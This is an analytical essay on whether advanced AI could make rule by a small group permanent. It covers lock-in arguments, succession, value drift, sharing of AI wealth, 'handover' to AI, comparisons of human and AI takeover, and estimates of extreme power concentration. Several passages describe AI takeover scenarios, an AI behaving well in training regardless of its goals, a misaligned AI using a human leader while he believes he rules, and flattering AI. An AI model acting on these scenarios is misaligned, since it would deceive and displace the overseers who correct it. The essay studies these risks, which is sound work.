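The economist Bryan Caplan nonetheless considers succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. In *What the Future Holds*, he writes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He and the political scientists may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died in 1976, so the regime survived by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's measure. But within a few years Deng Xiaoping had abandoned much of what Mao stood for, and life in China changed greatly.

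Caplan thinks this softening is common. He argues in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that revolutions favour bloodthirsty true believers, whereas stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who rule more mildly. On this view, an immortal founder might not make the regime last much longer, but he would prevent it from improving.

### The case that AGI would make permanent rule possible

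In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of the old causes of instability. They define a lock-in event as one before which the long-run future of some feature of the world is notably uncertain, and after which far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction would qualify. So would a dictatorship whose ruler could change course at any time but almost certainly never will, which is why they don't define lock-in as something nobody is able to change.

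The main claim of "AGI and Lock-In" is that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to pursue some goal and let it defend itself, the institution could keep pursuing that goal for at least millions of years. The paper claims that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. It uses "institution" broadly, to include a world government, a treaty or one man's dictatorship.

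The first requirement for lasting rule is to preserve the ruler's goals. People can't ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology, because only their text survives. A ruler with AGI could leave behind an AI that had studied his wishes in detail and could apply them to new situations. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, he could leave a copy of himself.

Digital information can last because copies can correct one another. Suppose three copies of a record each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error at a certain point, and a computer always accepts the majority version. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are:

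3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

With three copies, the risk of error is about 3 in a million, and with five it falls to about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies' errors are independent. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that affects every copy, the total risk with three copies is over 30 times as high, and adding more copies barely reduces it. Finnveden and his co-authors think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults. For larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre, they propose keeping copies all over the world.

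The institution also needs AI that will carry out the goal. No one yet knows how to guarantee this, but permanent rule requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than people. It also doesn't have to outperform less obedient AI, because a dominant power could ban competitors. That would let its engineers use slow and expensive methods. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI with its own goals to end up ruling instead.

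### Keeping the goal from drifting

An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change what it wants. *AGI and Lock-in* describes several safeguards against this value drift. The rulers could store the original AI untouched and start a fresh copy whenever they faced a hard decision. They could reset working AIs frequently, test them in simulated crises and have less experienced copies supervise them. They might also be able to read the AIs' thoughts for signs of doubt.

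The assumption of independence is much weaker here. A faulty chip in Norway doesn't cause one in Chile, but identical minds that hear the same persuasive argument may all change in the same way, and a majority vote would then approve the change. The proposed solution is to give each copy the facts and arguments in a different order and see whether they still agree. That would catch conclusions that depend on the order, but not an argument that persuades every copy in any order.

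The institution could then refuse to consider the argument. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that nothing new ever came up. The world would stagnate, but a ruler who cared only about staying in power might accept that.

Finnveden and his co-authors admit that their case is less certain here than elsewhere. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift.

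### Surviving disasters and enemies

Natural disasters matter more over a million years than in a human lifetime. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that one will destroy humanity this century or cause a collapse from which it never recovers. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so at that rate humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through them all.

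A civilisation run by AI should be sturdier. Giant asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared, and they would be immune to pandemics. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals in one to two billion years, but that leaves plenty of time to move to other stars.

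If the institution no longer needed anyone's work, its human enemies would be weak. They couldn't hurt it by striking, so they would have to attack, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power probably at least equal to a human brain's. At that rate, watching eight billion people all day would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold each decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the annual cost to $7 trillion, which a much richer world could easily afford.

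The institution probably wouldn't need such close surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could cause worldwide destruction and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Finnveden and his co-authors worry most about hackers, because a single flaw could do more damage in a world where everything depends on one system.

### How ten years of power could become a million

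A ruler could start with only some of this technology. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty years to make itself secure for forty, and so on.

If rulers had a constant 1% risk of losing power each year, their chance of lasting a million years would be practically zero. Their chance is much better if the risk keeps falling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years and in each later period, but that each period is twice as long as the last. Their chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. If the risk per period also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of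 never losing power is about 81%. The long-run result therefore depends much more on whether rulers can keep reducing the danger than on how safe they are at the start.

A small ruling group would have strong selfish reasons to try to make its rule permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If wars and revolutions also came ten times as fast, a ruler who would otherwise have faced a 1% yearly risk of losing power would have a 2% chance of lasting 40 years, instead of 67%. Even a ruler who only wanted to die peacefully in office would have to make his regime far more stable than any before it, and keeping it stable for another thousand years might then take little extra effort.

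MacAskill adds three ways in which people could carry their values into the distant future:

- **They could stop dying.** He imagines a Stalin who copied his mind into computers in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **They could design their successors.** Most new beings would probably be AI, and their makers could choose what they wanted. A dictator would then need no secret police, because his subjects would sincerely support him.
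- **They could edit their own minds.** A zealot might make himself unable to doubt his religion, and also make himself want to stay that way.

Values could stop changing even without a dictator if people could design their successors. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might end it.

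MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future had equal chances of being wonderful or worthless, a one-third reduction would be like learning enough to be 79% confident of one or the other. He therefore expects this century to settle a lot about the future but leave most of it open. The estimate is his own judgement and isn't derived from data.

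### Would the system rot?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities, clubs and companies can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

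In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how large systems decay. Each change to a big computer program connects parts that used to be separate, which makes the next change harder. Eventually it is easier to write a new program than to change the old one. Laws grow tangled in the same way, although a determined ruler can simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did for Roman law. Older companies grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay too, but he doesn't claim to know.

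Frequent resets to a tested version, or a ban on change, would prevent some of this decay. But a government that never changed could meet a problem its founders hadn't foreseen, and one that kept adapting would build up the tangled connections Hanson describes.

Decay might not end a world government's rule, though. People abandon old software because someone has written something better, and empires often fall to healthier rivals. A decaying world government with a loyal robot army would have no rival to replace it. Hanson himself warns that without outside competition, governments become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. Decay could make permanent rule much worse for the people living under it without shortening it.

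### Would the rulers fall out or change their minds?

Djuve and colleagues find that coups have ended more regimes since 1789 than anything else, which suggests that the people closest to power are often the greatest threat to it. Robot soldiers might leave a dictator with few generals to fear, but owners who each commanded some of the robots would still have to fear one another. Even copies of Stalin might fight one another. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness.

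Rulers who expected such quarrels could agree on a compromise, build AI with the goal of upholding it, and put that AI in charge of the weapons. None of them could then break the agreement. The danger would come before they finished, while each still had a chance of taking everything.

A ruler might also choose to give up power, though today that is often dangerous. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personal dictators who lost power went into exile, went to prison or died, compared with 37% of leaders who had ruled through a dominant party. One likely reason is that personal dictatorships lack a party or professional army that could later enforce a promise of immunity. AI could help a dictator stay in power for ever, but if it reliably upheld such promises, it might also let him retire safely.

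Over a long reign, a ruler may make his rule irreversible before he has a change of heart. Suppose that each year he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up power and an equal chance of making his rule irreversible. One of the two will almost certainly happen within a few thousand years, and each is equally likely to come first. If he is instead three times as likely to make his rule irreversible as to give up power, it has a 75% chance of becoming permanent. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect and hand power back, but thinks such reflection is less likely than in an open society, because nobody could make him listen to an opposing argument.

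Careful thought might lead everyone to the same moral conclusions. Different rulers would then eventually want much the same thing, and it would matter less who had won. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is possible, but it would apply only to rulers who allowed such thinking. A regime that feared where philosophy might lead could ban it, along with any other source of drift. Even if the rulers became wise, everyone else would still depend on them.

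### Rival powers and alien civilisations

Permanent rule would be harder if several powers survived. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state with free neighbours must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, but what they see may destroy their faith in the system. He thinks this happened in the Soviet Union, where party members could see that people in freer countries were "richer and happier". Loyal AI would reduce this risk, since it could study foreign technology without becoming disillusioned, but the state would still have to keep up with its neighbours' weapons.

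Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He calls the figure a guess, and he made it long before today's AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that such a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change.

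Rivalry might also end in permanent stalemate. If defence became much easier than attack, each power could keep what it held for ever, and several small groups could each lock in their rule at home. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space if star systems turn out to be very hard to conquer, in which case the first division of the stars might change little afterwards. A balance of power protects rulers from one another, but it protects their subjects only if some of those rulers are willing to help them, or if people can leave.

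Aliens are the only rival that even a world government couldn't suppress in advance. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and so concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". A billion years isn't forever, but it is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. Finnveden and his co-authors also think aliens are what would most likely end an otherwise locked-in civilisation. Without aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

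### Locking in democracy

The same methods could protect elections. AI that controlled the police and the army could refuse orders from anyone who cancelled a vote, and rulers could not bribe or frighten it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that citizens could change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, and not by force.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop somebody from making everything permanent. Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to stop other groups from making their values permanent would also be strong enough to make its own permanent.

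The kind of democracy people locked in would also matter. Americans in 1790 had an elected government, but a machine that enforced their constitution exactly as written and allowed no amendments would have preserved slavery. A right to amend the rules guards against that, as long as voters can still change their minds. If a ruling party could design new citizens who would always support it, it could win elections for ever without breaking any rules.

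## Would a powerful few share, and would that be enough?

A small group that could rule for ever might still be generous, because superintelligence could let them enrich everyone else by giving away a tiny share of their income. Suppose the world's output grows a thousandfold and the AI's owners give away 0.1% of it. Everyone else would then share as much as the whole world produces today. Divided equally, that is roughly $14,000 a year per person, which would make most people richer than they are now.

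| World output compared with today | Share the owners must give away to match today's output |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which means ten years if output doubles every year and about 230 years at 3% growth. If people lost their wages when output had only doubled, the owners would have to give away half of it. So sharing would cost the owners most in the early years, when a new ruling group might feel least secure. The money people received might also buy less than it does today if the owners bid up the price of land and energy.

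### Would the owners want to give?

Governments already give away more than 0.1%. In 2024 the main donor countries spent about 0.33% of their national income on foreign aid, mostly for people who can't vote in those countries. The United Nations set a target of 0.7% in 1970, but most of these donors have never reached it.

Very wealthy people may be less generous than their wealth would suggest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people in rich countries keep striving for more long after they have enough to eat, and share little of it with strangers. The commenter mentions a common model in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before but always matters a little.

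In that model, giving away 0.1% of one's wealth lowers satisfaction by the same amount for a trillionaire as for a millionaire, because ln(0.999) is about −0.001. But giving away $1,000 lowers the millionaire's satisfaction by that same 0.001 and the trillionaire's by a millionth as much. So the hopeful argument works if other people's needs stay fixed while the owners get richer. It works less well if those needs grow, and the same reader notes that nobody 200 years ago would have called air conditioning a necessity.

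Owners who share their wealth can also stop sharing it. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency within months, and the people who relied on its clinics had no vote on the decision. When European elites offered the poor money instead of the vote, the poor faced the same risk that the payments would stop. An owner could hand over land or shares instead of making an annual payment, and a law could require AI companies to share their profits, but both protect people only while someone can enforce them against the owner.

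AI systems, rather than their human owners, might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. *All Watched Over* (2026) cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested this possibility with great uncertainty. The paper compares the arrangement to rule by a benevolent dictator.

### Comfort without a say

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes talking with someone who builds AI at a large lab. He expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want that, but he preferred it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo calls the deliberate version of this future "handover", and she found that many people in San Francisco consider it one of the better outcomes.

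The blogger Scott Alexander would be willing to tell a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Ruxandra Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that people who gave up oversight couldn't know whether the AI was still serving them, and that a permanent handover would bind generations who had never agreed to it.

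Nobody knows how many people in AI favour a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours one, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei denies supporting it, but Williams doesn't believe him.

Teslo is writing about rule by AI, but people who lived on a human owner's gifts would be in much the same position. Bales left open whether even a kind owner dominates people, and the philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the view that he does. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that being free means living at nobody's mercy. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind, so the slave has to watch the master's moods, flatter him and keep some opinions to himself.

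Suppose two families each get $14,000 a year. The first gets it under a law that the family's members can vote to change, and the second gets it because an owner decides every January to keep paying. Both can buy the same things, but only the second family has a reason never to criticise the owner, and that reason is stronger if his AI reads everything people write.

In Pettit's view, a state can tax and imprison people without dominating them if they share control of it as equals. An owner of superintelligence could have a state's power over people without giving them any such control.

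Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, people whose ruler will almost certainly stay kind are nearly as free as people with no ruler. That may be right for a single year, but small yearly risks add up, and most people want their grandchildren to be safe too.

However, wanting a say doesn't give people a way to keep it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes a handover but finds the proposed alternatives either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

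### What would happen to the other 99.9%?

The value-capture argument also concerns what the owners would do with the resources they kept. If they kept 99.9% of the world's resources, their gifts could make everyone comfortable and still have very little effect on how civilisation turned out.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the most detailed reasons for caring about this in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). Their "best feasible future" is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They score other futures by comparing them with gambles between that future and extinction. A future exactly as good as a coin toss between the two scores 50%, and they call anything higher "mostly great".

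They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they want without harming others. There is no war, science advances and nature has recovered. Most people would happily accept this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might be worth far less than half of what was possible, because a single mistake that nobody noticed could waste most of the value:

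- Digital minds might far outnumber people. If people owned them like any other software, most of the minds in existence might live much worse lives than they could have. If every digital mind had a vote, they would soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way.
- Engineers might create beings that felt constant bliss but had no friends and knew nothing. That would be close to ideal if only experience matters and close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too.
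- Governments might let the first to arrive claim whole star systems, which could leave space to a tiny number of people. Dividing it equally might give much of it to people who wasted it.

An average score can hide such mistakes if the future's value is the product of several factors. A future that scores 100% on four factors and 10% on the fifth averages 82%, but is worth only 10% of the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse model five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In their model, the mean value of a future is about 3% of the maximum, and even a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 3.4%.

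The target is also narrower on some moral views than on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if, by its standards, very few futures are nearly as good as the best one.

| How value adds up | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value | Nearly all reachable resources, put to almost exactly the best use |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same, because people can affect only a tiny part of the universe |
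| The good that humanity adds has a limit, and bad things count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| The good that humanity adds has a limit, after subtracting the bad | Much less, so a wide range of futures qualify |

On the first view, a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count. On the third, bad things around a single star could spoil a civilisation spanning 10²² stars. Only the fourth view is easygoing. Oddly, it also implies that if huge amounts of good and bad almost cancelled out, one extra happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

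They also show why the stakes could be large. In one illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives are worth 10% of the best possible future on average. Preventing extinction for certain would raise the expected value of the future by 2 percentage points (0.2 × 10%), while making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would raise it by 72 (0.8 × 90%).

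Anyone who thinks that happy lives on Earth matter in themselves, and that empty galaxies are no loss, can reject both the first view in the table and this conclusion. The percentages are also easy to misread, because a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be bleak, according to the reply defending the series in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Even today's world with all the harm and pain removed might score that low.

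### Why several rulers might do better than one

If only a narrow range of futures would be great, someone has to aim for one. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that everyone will come to share the right values. Moral truths, if they exist, may be too strange to motivate people. If they don't exist, people who start with different values have no reason to end up with the same very specific ones. They also think self-interest is unlikely to produce a great future by accident.

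They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. The article *Moral trade* gives an example in which Greg badly wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul badly wants Greg to give to the poor. Paul gives up meat in return for Greg giving 1% of his income to charity, and both think the world is better as a result.

Trade could achieve much more in space. Suppose Anna wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere, while Ben cares only about what happens in the Milky Way. If each owns half of every galaxy, each gets half of what they want. If Anna swaps her half of the Milky Way for Ben's half of every other galaxy, Ben gets everything he wants and Anna gets almost everything.

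A lone ruler has nobody to trade with. An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose one person in 100 has values that would lead to the best future, and everyone else's values would produce nothing of worth. Suppose rulers are a random sample of humanity and hold equal shares of the world's resources. Suppose also that trade lets anyone with the right values secure half of the value that was possible, however small their share.

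| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one has the right values | Expected value without trade | Expected value with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | 50% |

Adding rulers makes the result more predictable, but it improves the average result only if they trade. Threats therefore weaken the argument, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. Somebody who knew that Anna hated suffering could threaten to create it unless she paid. If one person in 100 would do that, a group of 1,000 rulers almost certainly includes one, and extortion could cancel the gains from trade or leave the world worse off than before. A lone ruler has nobody to threaten him. Sharing power among many therefore helps most when the rulers can also agree to outlaw threats and enforce the ban.

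### Goods that people would rather buy together

Even people with ordinary, mostly selfish values might produce a better future if there were many of them. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor define a moral public good as something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries.

Suppose a dollar that anyone spends on ending factory farming is worth as much to you as one cent spent on yourself. You will spend your dollar on yourself. But if 1,000 people who feel the same way each agree to give a dollar, the cause receives $1,000, which is worth as much to each of them as $10 spent on themselves. They would all vote for a one-dollar tax on each of them, even though none of them would give the dollar alone.

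Fifty people with the same feelings would not make this agreement, because their joint $50 would be worth only 0.5 to each. It makes sense only for groups of more than 100. So if 50 owners ran the world, they could neglect something that citizens would pay for if they ran it, even if the owners were just as kind as everyone else. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively conclude that it is better to spread power fairly widely.

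This result depends on the owners' selfish wants never running out. Suppose each extra unit of luxury is worth less to a ruler than the one before, and the 100th is worth only 0.01 to him, the same as a unit spent on causes he believes in. With 100,000 units to spend, he would spend 100 on himself and the other 99,900 on those causes. A very rich ruler might then spend 99.9% of the world's resources on moral ends without anyone persuading him. The danger in that case is that he alone would choose the causes.

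### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Much depends on what kind of person would end up in charge. In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson compares a world takeover by a person with one by an AI, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

People who would take over the world are probably worse than the average person. Davidson expects them to score highly on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Some might be vengeful or sadistic, and he thinks an AI is less likely to be either. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being kind, honest and helpful. Developers can also watch AI systems far more closely than parents can watch a child. An AI able to seize power would be too clever to make some of the disastrous mistakes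 a person might make, although a person who took an AI's advice could avoid those too.

But an AI that took over would also be unusual, because its training would have failed in some way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher scores are better. AI values average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because nobody knows what a future AI will want. If any person or AI scoring below −1 would seize power, the people who did would average −1.5 and the AIs −2.8.

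Davidson finds this model too pessimistic about AI. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect rules and other people's rights, and an AI could lack that respect and still have kind goals. If seizing power revealed nothing about goals, the averages would stay at 0 for people and 1 for AI.

He also doubts parts of his own argument. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward things like clear plans, tidy code and finishing on time. An AI that cared mainly about those things might fill the future with activity of no value to anyone. And a ruler who had total security and every luxury would have less reason to mistreat people than dictators have had.

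Commenters on LessWrong attacked the comparison. Some said that a clever AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so good behaviour is weak evidence about them. AI also picks up goals that nobody intended. In one simple case, a system meant to recognise tumours had learned to recognise measuring rulers. Davidson's critics worried most about extinction, which hardly any human wants but an AI with strange goals might cause. One of them argued that people's situation could still improve as long as they were alive.

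Others were less sure that powerful humans would share. No one has ever held that much power, and even Hitler needed other people's cooperation. One commenter thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. Another replied that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear, so they would keep some around. People kept around for that reason could still lack freedom.

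One commenter argued that even if life near a dictator were worse, most of the universe might go fairly well in the far future, because power-hungry people rarely care what happens in other galaxies. Someone else asked why such a ruler would leave those galaxies to others instead of storing up their energy for himself.

These disagreements are mostly about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Davidson's case looks strong if it is easy, but if it is hard, the critics are probably right that an AI would be worse. Davidson's picture of the human ruler also fits coup leaders better than it fits some other small groups of owners. The executives in Hadshar's Apex AI story gain control through mergers and committees, so they need not be as ruthless as someone who overthrows a government. Most people would have no say under either kind of ruler.

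### The case for letting a few decide

A small ruling group can prevent wars and arms races, as Bostrom argued about singletons, and stop anyone from making the threats that worry Moorhouse and MacAskill. If its members also meant well, a period of rule by a few might lead to a better future than a struggle between many powers.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticizes a plan of this sort that Alexander wants to keep available. The more responsible AI companies would race ahead, spend their lead on safety, and release their most powerful system only when a less careful rival was about to catch up. The post argues that this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate, because both plans assume that "we are the good guys". The criticism is fair, because people who want power nearly always think they would use it well. But some of them may be right, and Alexander's plan may still be better than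 letting the least careful company win.

A well-meaning ruler could also use AI to help him think. It could explain moral philosophy, predict the results of his plans and argue against them better than any human critic. But Stefan Torges, who writes for Forethought, thinks this help is limited because AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". A ruler may need to live with his decisions for years before he becomes wiser. He might also choose an AI that flatters him, as the users who gave high ratings to Claude's most disempowering conversations seem to have done.

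The group could also promise to hand power back. One LessWrong commenter proposed a version for AI in which a "guardian" system governs for a fixed term, after which people decide whether to keep it, replace it or end the arrangement. This protects people only if they can remove the guardian even when it resists.

### Rulers who gave up power

Some rulers have given up power, but usually for reasons that a ruler with obedient superintelligence would not have. Sulla resigned as dictator of Rome around 79 BC, after killing hundreds of his opponents and rewriting the constitution to favor his own side. George Washington gave up his command in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. His soldiers were citizens who had just fought a king, and they might well have refused to serve him if he had tried to become one.

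Augusto Pinochet left office in Chile in 1990 because he had lost a 1988 referendum he expected to win. On the night of the vote, the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition was winning, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. An automated air force would have had no such commander. In South Africa, F. W. de Klerk negotiated an end to white rule after years of strikes, unrest and foreign sanctions, pressures that AI could also weaken.

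The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020). He found that rulers deliberately chose to share power in at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and made mistakes, such as calling an election they lost, starting a war they couldn't win or allowing small reforms that they could no longer control. A superintelligent adviser would be very good at preventing such mistakes, so a ruler who wanted to keep power would be much more likely to succeed.

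King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan is one of the clearest examples of a ruler who chose to give up power. He had a new constitution drafted, abdicated in 2006 and left his son to oversee the first parliamentary elections in 2008, though no powerful movement was demanding them and many of his subjects preferred the monarchy. But in the early 1990s his government had driven out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, who were still living in refugee camps in Nepal when the elections took place.

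## How likely do researchers think it is?

Few people have published a probability that a small group will end up in charge for good. The most detailed estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article in Forethought's newsletter. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

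### Heads of government and company leaders

Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, a dictator's country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, an elected president or prime minister works with a top AI company to take control. Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can notice the company's growing power and stop it.

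The two largest routes avoid that obstacle. An autocrat already rules his own country, so he doesn't need a coup. He only needs better AI than the free countries have. If a president joins forces with a company, the president supplies the army and the legal authority and the company supplies the AI, so the government that might have stopped the company becomes its partner.

Chinese companies own very little of the world's AI computing power, so an autocracy would start far behind. If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, this route looks hard. But the estimate covers the whole century, which is long enough for an autocracy to take the lead.

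The ranges around these figures are wide, as nonplus acknowledges. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into steps makes it easier to criticise, but small disagreements about each step multiply. If a route has four steps, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole route has a 6% chance. At 60% each, the chance is 13%, and at 40% it is less than 3%. Two careful people who disagree only a little about each step could therefore differ fivefold about the whole route.

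### How 23% becomes 11%

To get a probability without the two assumptions, we have to multiply the 23% by the chance that both hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that if it does, there is a 60% chance that someone solves alignment:

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.23 ≈ 0.11

The answer depends heavily on those two guesses.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Fewer than 25 people control the future |
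|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 60% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 20% |

Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, as in the second row, should think rule by a few people is very unlikely, because the AI would not obey them. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out any group that took over with weaker AI or with AI that obeyed only for a while.

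The 11% is also much lower than the chance that most people lose power. Under the same guesses, there is a 32% chance that superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved. If AI took control in half of those cases, that would add 16 percentage points to the 11%. There is also a 37% chance that superintelligence arrives, obeys its operators and leaves at least 25 people in control. Democracy might survive in those cases, but power might also go to an oligarchy of 500 families, which is too large to count towards the 23%.

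Changing one of these numbers while leaving the others alone is risky, because the chance of rule by a few depends on how alignment is solved. It would be lower than 23% if people solved alignment because governments had slowed the race and shared control of AI. It would be higher if one project solved alignment because it was far enough ahead to take its time.

Some futures don't fit into either category. In the comments on Forethought's LessWrong post about AI-enabled coups, one contributor argued that if AI seized a country and then handed it to the person who had ordered the coup, alignment was probably going well. Another replied that a misaligned AI might go on using people until it no longer needed them. Commenters then discussed a leader who believes he is in charge while the AI uses him for as long as he is useful. This would look like a human coup to everyone else, but an estimate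 that assumes alignment has been solved would leave it out.

### What foreign policy experts expect

Company leaders account for only 8% because governments can stop them, but many foreign policy experts expect that advantage to weaken. Brandt and Segal report that 75% of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey expect non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. Almost 70% think frontier AI labs will gain the most. CFR's questionnaire also counted civil society groups, militias and criminal networks as non-state actors, so the 75% figure doesn't refer only to AI companies. A company could also gain a lot of leverage without coming close to ruling.

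The survey also asked how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Respondents answered with a slider: 46% expect the ability to stay with a few actors, and 54% expect it to spread. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of how likely each outcome is. Few respondents were undecided, as only 10% put the slider near the middle.

Brandt and Segal received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR emailed the survey to its individual and corporate members and to members of a global network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. On a five-point scale, 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five, but only 39% did so for technical developments in AI. CFR presents the results as experts' expectations and doesn't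 claim that they represent the wider population.

Age made a large difference.

| Age | Respondents | Expect frontier AI to stay with a few actors |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and older | 95 | 32% |

Without the oldest group, about 57% would expect concentration, which would reverse the headline result. The survey can't show which generation is right. Older experts may remember how other technologies spread, or younger ones may know more about the cost of training AI.

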